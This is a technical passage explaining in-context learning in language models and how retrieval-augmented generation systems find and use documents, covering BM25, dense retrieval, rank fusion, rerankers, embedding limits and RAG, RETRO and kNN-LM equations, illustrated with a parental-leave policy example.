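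These results contradict those of Min and colleagues less than they seem to. Every model that Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3 or smaller, and Wei and colleagues count the whole GPT-3 family as small because none of its models could follow reversed labels. The labels in the two experiments also provide different evidence, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning shows. Suppose each correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary task over the reversed task by four, and each wrong label divides them by four. Among 32 random labels, about 16 are correct and 16 are wrong, so they cancel out and the odds still favour the ordinary task. Even a perfect statistician choosing between these two tasks would therefore choose the ordinary one. But 32 reversed labels multiply the odds in favour of the reversed task by 4³², or about 18 billion billion, which should overcome almost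 any prior.

The random-label experiment alone can't show that a model ignores labels. GPT-J lost less than 10 points when all the labels in its prompt were wrong, which is stronger evidence because a model that weighed the labels properly would have switched to the reversed task.

Random labels do severe damage when the model has not learned a link between the inputs and labels in training. When Chaudhry and Gadkari shuffled the labels for small transformers they had trained to classify lists of numbers, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance. A company's private invoice codes are probably closer to this case than to film reviews, so if someone pastes in three invoices with the wrong codes, the model's training is unlikely to make up for it.

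Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. With every label reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. They kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", instruction tuning helped, and the smallest model gained 9.6 points. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the training included no reversed labels.

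The same model can change its behaviour during training, so size and instruction tuning don't fully explain how models respond to examples. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave reversed labels to successive snapshots of OLMo 3 and found that it switched suddenly between following them and ignoring them. They also built prompts with a misleading pattern. For example, a prompt might show 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then ask for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern in the answers would give 4 instead of 8.

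On this test, the version with 32 billion weights was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Two snapshots whose training differs by about 1% can therefore score equally well on standard tests but use the same examples in opposite ways. The larger model did the sums more often than the one with 7 billion weights, but it still switched. All the snapshots come from before the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. That training might make the model's behaviour steadier, or it might lock in whichever behaviour the model had at the time.

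### Unfamiliar tasks and longer prompts

Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. They suggested that a few examples are enough to show the layout and the possible answers, and that adding more mainly helps a model learn the link between inputs and labels, which their models hardly used. If so, more examples should keep helping when the task is new.

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested this with nine tasks chosen so that a model's training would help as little as possible. One task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, and another is to decide whether a list of moves leads through a maze. De Wynter gave four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, between 0 and 100 examples and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had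 learned a task would score at most 95%.

The table gives the language models' average accuracy with the best type of prompt and, where de Wynter tested them, the accuracy of the best of several simple machine-learning methods. The averages for the stack and reversal tasks cover fewer than four models. All the tasks except the last have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50% on them.

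| Task | Language models | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Verify a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Verify operations on a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Verify a path through a maze | 63% | – |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | – |

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, since the simple methods trained on 2,000 examples. Still, the results differ widely between tasks that look similar. The models were good at verifying a vending machine's balance but very poor at calculating it, however many examples they were given.

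In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples. De Wynter notes that this agrees with *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024), which tested mainly one model and found gains on language and non-language problems from prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. Part of the improvement in de Wynter's tests comes from learning the answer format. On a second maze task, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 9% mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

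De Wynter also tested the models on items that were statistically less and less like the examples. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, about three and a half times as fast with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its reasoning, as with prompts that contained only examples. This weakness was harder to see when de Wynter excluded badly formatted answers. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning by a formal definition but is not robust, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt that may not hold for new inputs.

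Newer models do much better on a different kind of unfamiliar task. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models were given up to 49 points from a randomly generated curve and asked for its value at a new point. These curves could not have appeared in their training data. As the number of points grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that was set up for the kind of curve being tested. The errors were also well below those from copying the value at the nearest known point, so the models were doing more than copying. Curves with up to four input variables were no harder.

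Akata and colleagues drew the new points from the same range as the examples, though, and de Wynter's models had most trouble when new inputs differed from the examples. The two papers are therefore compatible, and both fit the conclusion of Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, that in-context learning goes beyond memorised text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. Someone who gives a model examples of routine invoices should check its results on unusual ones separately.

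### Order, wording and format

In early work on few-shot prompts, results ranged from almost random to as good as the best systems, depending on which examples the prompt contained, according to a summary in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023). *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that accuracy can also vary substantially when the same examples appear in a different order. It cites an experiment in which no change to wording or layout reliably removed the effect of order, and the engineers had to change how the model represented positions.

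De Wynter's results are more reassuring about long prompts. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy only slightly, and the same types of prompt still performed best. That may be because one example among 100 has less influence than one among four. Drawing a new set of examples for every question was worse and lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy.

The wording of the instructions also mattered less as the number of examples grew. De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, and the models did about as well as with real instructions, but only when the prompt had enough examples. Averaged over all prompt lengths, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with random instructions and 57% with real ones. Randomising the words of chain-of-thought prompts, including the reasoning in the examples, did far more harm and left the models averaging 23%.

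The Bayesian formula gives a reason to expect this. The instructions contribute one factor to the probability of a task and each example contributes another, so the instructions' share shrinks as examples are added. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves a version of this result for consistent examples. Contradictory examples or changes of format can prevent the model from identifying the task at all. A prompt in which half the invoices have dates like 3/4/26 and half have dates like 2026-04-03 may well be worse than a shorter one with a single date format.

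Average accuracy can hide much of this sensitivity. If an added passage turns five right answers out of 100 wrong and five wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though ten results have changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured such changes after adding text unrelated to the question. Of the kinds of text it compared, earlier questions and answers from the same dataset made the answers least stable, probably because they look most like the question being asked. Examples in a prompt have the same form, so irrelevant ones may make answers less stable as well as waste space.

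It is less certain how far these findings apply to current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Wynter left them out of the tests because users can't control that process, but expected them to do better on the nine tasks and still be brittle on inputs unlike the examples. Akata and colleagues used open models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Users can easily check the effect of examples on a particular job by running the same questions without examples, with examples, and with the examples reordered, then counting how many individual answers change.

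### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A company with several hundred correctly coded invoices could put them in every prompt or fine-tune a model on them. Studies comparing the two methods have given conflicting results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflict largely to unequal conditions. Some earlier studies compared models of different sizes or gave the two methods different numbers of examples, and at least one fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

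Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same strings from invented languages. One language uses the digits 1 to 9 and builds strings from nested rules, such as one that writes either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. A model that has learned the language should assign a higher probability to a new correct string than to one made incorrect by a single edit. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random correct string above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score makes the two methods comparable, whereas raw probabilities depend on the prompt and on each model's earlier training.

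With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought all 18 open models above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the largest number that fit in every model's context, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models and its lead grew with more examples, but in-context learning came close in three models of about 7 billion weights. In-context learning also depended heavily on the symbols used, and did worst when Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in tokens that were rare in a model's training data. Fine-tuning still worked well with those tokens.

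Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test language differed from the one in the examples. Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar one rule at a time, and both fine-tuning and in-context learning did well only on the language closest to the original. On MNLI, an ordinary English test of whether one sentence follows from another, they found fine-tuning generalised better to different data. But Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that in-context learning sometimes generalises more robustly than fine-tuning on the same data. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work with very long prompts in which fine-tuned models lost some of their general language ability.

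Fine-tuning therefore seems better when there are hundreds of examples and new cases will resemble them, particularly if the material contains many unusual codes. In-context learning is better suited to tasks that have few examples or still need the model's general abilities, which it leaves intact. For cases unlike the examples, neither method is reliably better. The invented-language results come from models with at most 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a current commercial model.

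Fine-tuning has a large one-time training cost, while examples in the prompt add to the cost of every call. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $10 per million input tokens, 512 examples of 100 tokens each add about 51 cents per call, before any discount for reused text. Coding 10,000 invoices this way would cost about $5,100 for the examples alone. A fine-tuned model would need only the new invoice each time, but GPT-6 Astra cannot be fine-tuned.

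## How relevant documents are found

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits every document into passages and stores them in an index, a data structure built for fast lookup. When a question arrives, the system matches it against the index, often using two methods and merging their results. It may then rerank the best candidates with a slower, more accurate model before putting the top few in the language model's context. Any of these steps can lose the relevant passage, and later steps can't recover it.

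### Splitting documents into passages

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words, as Lewis and colleagues did. In early trials, these fixed blocks gave better results than natural paragraphs, and overlapping the blocks did not help.

Splitting text at a fixed length can separate related information, though. Suppose the company's new leave policy opens with the heading "Parental leave, in force from 1 September 2026", and the sentence "Employees receive 20 weeks" comes 150 words later. That sentence falls into the second passage, which contains neither the word "parental" nor the date. A search for parental leave may miss this passage. If the search finds it, the passage still doesn't give the generator the date the rule took effect. Karpukhin and colleagues put the article's title at the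 start of every passage, which would solve both problems here as long as the title includes the date.

Tang and colleagues describe more elaborate remedies. Late chunking runs the whole document through a model before splitting it, so that each passage's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) reflects the surrounding pages. That helps the search, but the passage's text still lacks the date when it reaches the generator. Other methods split documents where a language model identifies a change of topic, or where the model's uncertainty suggests a boundary. They usually require running a model over the whole collection an extra time. Doc2query generates questions that a document might answer and adds them to its text before indexing, because people search with questions and documents mostly contain statements.

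### Matching words

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25. It gives a passage p a score for a question q by adding up a contribution from each word t in the question:

score(q, p) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L_avg))

IDF(t) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this version. N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so the inverse document frequency (IDF) is large for rare words. In a collection of 10,000 passages, "parental" might occur in 20, "leave" in 500 and "weeks" in 1,000, which would give them weights of 6.19, 2.99 and 2.30. A word like "of", occurring in 9,000 passages, would have a weight of 0.11.

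The second factor rises with f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage, but never reaches 1. With k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's weight, two give 63% and ten give 89%, so each repetition adds less than the one before. L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average passage length. The setting b controls how much the formula penalises long passages, from not at all (b = 0) to fully (b = 1).

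An inverted index makes the calculation fast. For each word, it lists the passages that contain the word and how often it appears in each, so the search can skip every passage that shares no word with the question. In very large collections, a system may also divide the documents into parts by topic and search only the most promising parts. *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) points out that a part's word counts alone don't show whether "parental" and "leave" occur in the same document or in different ones, so a system that relies on them to choose parts may skip the one that holds the answer.

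A more common problem is that people use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" would answer. BM25 doesn't count "villain" as a match for "bad guy". Similarly, an employee who asks about time off for a new baby may not find a policy that only says "parental leave".

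### Matching meaning

Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead of words. The dense passage retriever (DPR) of Karpukhin and colleagues uses two copies of BERT, a transformer that reads text instead of generating it. Training then adjusts the two separately. One copy, E_Q, turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, and the other, E_P, does the same for a passage. The score is their inner product:

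sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Because a passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, the system can compute the vectors of all passages in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to compute the question's vector and find the nearest stored vectors.

The two encoders learn from questions paired with a passage that answers them, p⁺, and several that don't, p⁻. Training minimises a contrastive loss:

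loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The fraction is a softmax, as in attention. If the right passage scores 4 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, the right one's share is 94% and the loss is 0.07. If the right passage scores 1 and the wrong ones 4 and 0, its share is 5% and the loss is 3.1. Reducing the loss therefore moves a question closer to its answer and further from other passages. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and, for each question, reused the right passages for the other 127 as most of the wrong ones. They added one harder wrong passage per question, which BM25 ranked highly but which did not contain the answer.

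The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR separately for each set of questions.

| Questions | BM25 | DPR | Both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
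| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, DPR beat BM25 after training on just 1,000 examples. SQuAD is the one dataset where DPR did not beat BM25, probably because the people who wrote its questions were looking at the passages and reused their words. The measure also counts any passage that contains the right string, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. For example, a page about a 20-week notice period would count as a correct result for the parental-leave question.

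DPR led on the kinds of questions it was trained on. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which BM25, with no training, beat three popular dense retrievers at finding text to help a language model. Yang and colleagues used a single BM25 query with search terms added by a language model, and got better average results than dense retrievers on ten datasets from BEIR, a varied collection of search tests. They argue that an embedding dilutes rare technical terms, which BM25 weights heavily. Dense retrievers also have blind spots for particular people, places and things, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that these are predictable.

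### Merging two lists

Since keyword and dense search miss different passages, many systems run both. Adding the scores requires a conversion rate, because the two scales have nothing to do with each other. Karpukhin and colleagues multiplied DPR's score by 1.1, a value they picked by testing. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoided the problem by using only each passage's position in each list:

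RRF(p) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of p in the list), with k = 60

A passage that both searches rank second scores 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323. A passage that one search ranks first and the other ranks tenth scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so the passage with two second places ranks higher. With k = 0 instead of 60, the scores would be 1.0 and 1.1, and the order would reverse. A large k reduces the effect of one very high rank from a single search.

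Cormack and colleagues chose k = 60 in a pilot test that merged results from 30 configurations of one search engine. The merged results had a mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, of 0.2145, compared with 0.2016 for the best single configuration. Every k they tried from 10 to 100 gave between 0.212 and 0.215, so the exact value hardly mattered. In later tests, the merged list was usually better than the best input list. None of these tests involved embeddings, which came into use for search later.

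The method can rank a passage too low when only one search finds it. Suppose each search returns its top 100 passages. If BM25 ranks a passage first because it contains the exact invoice code in the question, but dense retrieval misses it, the passage scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that both searches rank 60th scores 2/120, or 0.0167, and ranks higher.

### Reading question and passage together

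DPR computes a passage's vector before the question arrives, so the same 768 numbers must serve every possible question. A reranker, or cross-encoder, puts the question and one passage into a single input, where attention can compare every word of one with every word of the other, and produces a relevance score. Khattab and Zaharia (2020) report in *ColBERT* that rerankers built on BERT improved the ranking score on MS MARCO, a set of 9 million passages with questions from Bing, by almost 7% over the best earlier methods. The rerankers also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, none of which the system can do in advance. Systems therefore usually run a reranker only on a shortlist, which in these tests held 1,000 passages.

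A reranker only reorders the passages that the first search returns, so it can't add relevant ones that the search missed. In *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a test based on a Chinese web search engine, reranking BM25's top 50 passages raised the main ranking score from 21.0 to 56.8. Recall, the share of relevant passages found, stayed at 70% for the top 50. A dense retriever reached 91.3% recall without reranking.

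ColBERT is a compromise that Khattab and Zaharia call late interaction. It encodes question and passage separately, like DPR, but keeps one vector for every token. For each question token it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these best matches:

score(q, p) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

Here q_i is the vector for the question's i-th token and p_j is the vector for the passage's j-th token. The system can still compute the passage vectors in advance. As a reranker, ColBERT was more than 170 times as fast as existing BERT rerankers. It needs more storage than DPR because a 100-word passage takes well over 100 vectors instead of one, although each is smaller. *ColBERTv2* (2021) aimed to reduce this storage and improve the results.

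### The old policy and the new one

None of these scores measures whether a passage is still valid. For example, two passages of average length might each use the words "parental", "leave" and "weeks" once, with one giving 16 weeks of leave and the other 20. With the weights above, BM25 scores both at 5.22 for the question "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The numbers 16 and 20 don't affect the score because they aren't in the question. If the old passage uses "parental" twice, it scores 6.28 and ranks first.

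Dense retrieval is unlikely to do better, since it is trained to place a question close to passages that answer it, and both of these do. In ColBERT, each word of the question matches either passage about equally well. Rank fusion can't correct a mistake that both searches make. A reranker that scores one passage at a time has no information about whether a newer version exists. Khattab and Zaharia mention a later model, duoBERT, that compares two passages directly, but it would still need the dates in its input and some basis for ranking the later passage higher.

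The relevance score can't fix this problem. The company can delete the old policy, or store a date with each passage and filter by it. Either way, a person or program still has to identify which entries are stale. The benchmark for RAG systems in *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can simulate ordinary updates, including the removal of stale entries.

### A limit on what one embedding can return

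For a retriever with one vector per passage, there is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many different sets of results such a retriever can produce. Take n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k of them, some question should return exactly that set. Each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by at least 2γ (gamma), because a system that relied on tiny differences would fail with the slightest noise. If all vectors have length 1 and d entries, then

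C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof starts with any two different sets. Some document A is only in the first, and some document B is only in the second. A's score must be at least 2γ higher than B's with the first set's question vector, and at least 2γ lower with the second's. This is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, yet they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the small ones.

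With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the minimum number of entries per vector is as follows.

| Documents | Any 2 | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The proven minimum size is therefore not a problem when someone wants two or ten passages, but it becomes one when requests combine conditions freely and have hundreds of correct results.

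Real models may need many more dimensions than the minimum. Weller and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the test answers, without using any text, and found that returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. But part of that difference comes from the training method. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, succeeded with far fewer dimensions by using a different loss. They also proved that the dimension needed for the largest possible score gap grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the number of documents to return and n is the total number of documents. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion increases this dimension by only about half.

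### The LIMIT test and the replies to it

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether the limit matters for real models. The test has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two correct profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people.

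The leading embedding models struggled to reach even 20% recall in their top 100 results, although the task looks trivial. When the collection held only the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model still found less than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. BM25 was nearly perfect on the full test, and a ColBERT-style model did far better than the single-vector models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly. But BM25's success depended on exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models.

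The theorem is sound, but it doesn't explain these scores. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the small version of the test, while the models had up to 4,096. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) noted in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five are enough in principle for the full test. They were responding to an earlier version of the theorem, and their figure allows the gaps between document scores to be arbitrarily small. But 4,096 dimensions is several hundred times as many, which leaves plenty of room for larger gaps.

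They blamed the unusual material instead, since few ordinary documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Fine-tuning on similar data raised recall in the top ten from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had also tried this but reached only 2.8%, which they took as evidence against this explanation. The two groups prepared their training data differently, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's recall on MS MARCO by more than 40%. A multi-vector model, which like ColBERT keeps a vector for each token, improved from 40% to 98% on LIMIT and lost about 1% on MS MARCO.

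Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the passage vectors fixed and used the known answers to compute the best possible vector for each question. Recall was above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets. Trained question encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. On BRIGHT, whose questions take some reasoning to match with a document, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights had 98% recall on its training questions and 25% on new ones. The 95% is a lenient ceiling, because it shows that a good vector exists, not that an encoder could compute it from the question. Still, the results suggest that on these datasets the passage vectors are good enough and the main difficulty is placing a new question correctly among them.

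Too few dimensions can still cause failures in practice. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to this cause. Its embeddings had at most 384 dimensions, and the hardest tenth of queries needed 256, while the easiest needed 32.

Retrieval can also get worse as the collection grows. When S and colleagues mixed a million unrelated passages into SciFact, a set of scientific abstracts, single-vector recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. Each irrelevant passage added may score higher than the one with the answer. A company that indexes every file it owns may therefore get worse results than one that indexes only its current policies.

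Most of the proposed remedies use several vectors per passage. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, built a family of search tasks where single vectors must grow exponentially to rank all relevant documents first, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. Single-vector models did poorly on their test, ANDOR, and fine-tuning barely helped them, though it improved multi-vector models a lot. An existing system may be able to switch to multiple vectors without training a new model, though it would still need more storage. Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, found that the token vectors inside single-vector models already work for multi-vector matching, and got better results from them with no further training.

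### Trees and graphs

The methods described so far treat passages as separate items, but some systems also index how passages relate. RAPTOR groups similar passages, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. Microsoft's GraphRAG extracts people, things and their relations from the text, links them in a graph, and summarises each densely connected region. Both systems can then use the summaries to answer questions that no single passage answers, such as what the main themes of an archive are.

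Building such an index can require running a model over the entire collection and repeating some of that work when documents change. A summary can also omit a figure that someone later asks for. Tang and colleagues judge that structure is worth adding only when the reasoning a task needs follows that structure and the structure holds information that similarity can't supply. They expect these conditions to become harder to meet as embedding models improve. This is their assessment of the literature, not a measurement, but some of the newer methods they list are consistent with it. SubgraphRAG argues that simple retrieval from a graph is competitive, and others replace extracted relations with easily computed records of which names or words occur together.

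In the parental-leave case, the missing information is that one policy replaces the other. A graph could store that as a link, which a search could follow to the current version. Indexes built on an ontology, a fixed scheme of types and relations for a subject, can hold such links, but people have to write the scheme by hand and revise it as the subject changes. That is more work than deleting the file when only one policy is outdated.

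## How retrieved documents reach the model, in fixed pipelines and in searches the model runs

Most systems today put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. The original RAG system, built by Lewis and colleagues, instead ran the generator on the question with one passage at a time, then took a weighted average of the results. The generator never processed two passages together, which is a problem when passages conflict.

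### The original equations

Write z for a passage. The retriever gives each passage a weight by applying a softmax to the usual dense retrieval scores:

p_η(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here q(x) is the embedding of the question, d(z) is the embedding of the passage, and η (eta) now stands for the weights of the retriever. Only the top few passages count, five or ten of them in training. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of averaging. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer:

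p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) × Π_i p_θ(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_{i−1})

RAG-Token allows a different passage for every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p_η(z | x) × p_θ(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_{i−1})

The two formulas use the same terms and differ only in the order of multiplying and adding. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the complete answer under each passage, then averages across passages. RAG-Token averages across passages at each token, then multiplies the averages.

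In the parental-leave example, suppose the search returns both policies and gives the old one a weight of 0.6 and the new one 0.4. With either policy in view, the generator gives that policy's figure a probability of 0.9 and the other figure 0.05. RAG-Sequence then yields

p(16 weeks) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

p(20 weeks) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39

The system returns the outdated answer, although the generator read both policies correctly. The generator's confidence was the same in both runs, so the result depended on the retrieval weights, which depend on how well a passage matches the question. Printing the date on each policy wouldn't help, because the generator never receives both dates in the same run.

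The two formulas give the same result for a one-token answer but differ on longer answers. Suppose the old policy offers 16 weeks at full pay and the new one 20 weeks at half pay, and that the generator is as sure of the pay as of the number, whichever number it has just written.

| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks at full pay (old policy) | 49% | 31% |
| 20 weeks at half pay (new policy) | 33% | 15% |
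| 20 weeks at full pay (neither) | 5% | 22% |
| 16 weeks at half pay (neither) | 5% | 22% |

RAG-Token gives each of the two invented combinations a higher probability than the current terms. The passage weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout, so after writing "20" the system doesn't give more weight to the passage that the 20 came from.

The same mixing helps when passages complement each other. The quiz clue about Hemingway named two novels, each from a different passage, and RAG-Token was better than RAG-Sequence at writing such clues. On Natural Questions, where answers are short, RAG-Sequence scored slightly higher, at 44.5% against 44.1%. RAG-Sequence is harder to run because its formula doesn't break down into a probability for each next token, so Lewis and colleagues had to generate candidate answers from each passage separately and then score them under the other passages too.

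The training data did not label which passages the system should retrieve. Training only raised the probability of the correct answer, and the formula determined how much credit each passage got. If the right answer is 20 weeks, the new policy contributes 0.36 of the 0.39, or 92%, although it has only 40% of the weight. The gradient for its score is the difference between those two shares, so training pushes the score up. Lewis and colleagues did not train the passage encoder, since changing it would have meant embedding the collection again at intervals. Training the question encoder raised RAG-Sequence's score on the development questions from 41.2%, with the retriever frozen, to 44.0%.

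### Where the text enters

Putting all the passages into one prompt removes the weighted average, so the retrieval scores only determine which passages are included and in what order. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used prompts of five passages followed by the question in its experiments on small models. A generator that receives both policies in the same prompt can detect that one is dated later. This method requires only that the user can send text to the model. Its drawback is that long inputs take a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

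An early way to reduce that computation was to encode the passages separately. Izacard and Grave (2020) did this in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, with a method they called Fusion-in-Decoder. It uses a transformer with an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the answer while attending to those vectors. The encoder processes each passage separately, joined to the question, and the decoder receives all the results together. For a hundred passages of 250 tokens, each of the encoder's attention operations takes 6.25 million comparisons in total, against 625 million if the same text is encoded in one piece.

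The decoder can draw on both leave policies at once, which RAG-Sequence can't. The order of the passages makes no difference because the encoder receives no information about their positions in the list (*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, 2024). Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, while most systems that copied answers out of passages stopped improving at 10 to 20.

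Fusion-in-Decoder had to be trained to use many passages, however. When Izacard and Grave trained it on 5 passages per question and tested it on 100, it scored 37.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.5% when it was trained on 100. A short extra round of training with 100 passages raised the 37.8% to 45.0%. Using Fusion-in-Decoder therefore requires the model's weights and a set of training questions.

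RETRO builds retrieval into the network itself. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, designed it to search while it writes:

1. The system divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens. When a chunk is complete, a frozen BERT model turns it into an embedding.
2. A search finds the most similar chunks in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 10 milliseconds. Each result comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its source.
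3. A small encoder turns these results into vectors.
4. While the model writes the next chunk, every third layer from the sixth onwards attends to those vectors.

The fourth step uses cross-attention, which follows the same formula as ordinary attention but takes its queries from the text being processed and its keys and values from the retrieved text. If a chunk of a letter to staff breaks off at "the length of parental leave is", the search may return a similar letter and its continuation, which contains the figure. Retrieval can't help with the first chunk of a text, because nothing has been retrieved yet. Performance improved with more results per chunk, up to about 40, and then began to fall. Borgeaud and colleagues usually trained RETRO from scratch, but they also added the retrieval layers to existing models and trained those. Both approaches change the architecture, which only someone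 who holds the weights can do.

A fourth method leaves the network alone and changes its output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, called it kNN-LM, after the k nearest neighbours it looks up. Its store has an entry for almost every word in a collection. As *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) explains, the key of an entry is a vector for all the words before a given word, and the value is the word itself, so a text of n words makes n − 1 entries. To predict the next word, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the current text. The words attached to them form a second set of probabilities, with closer neighbours counting for more, and the system mixes the two sets:

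p(w) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(w) + λ × p_kNN(w)

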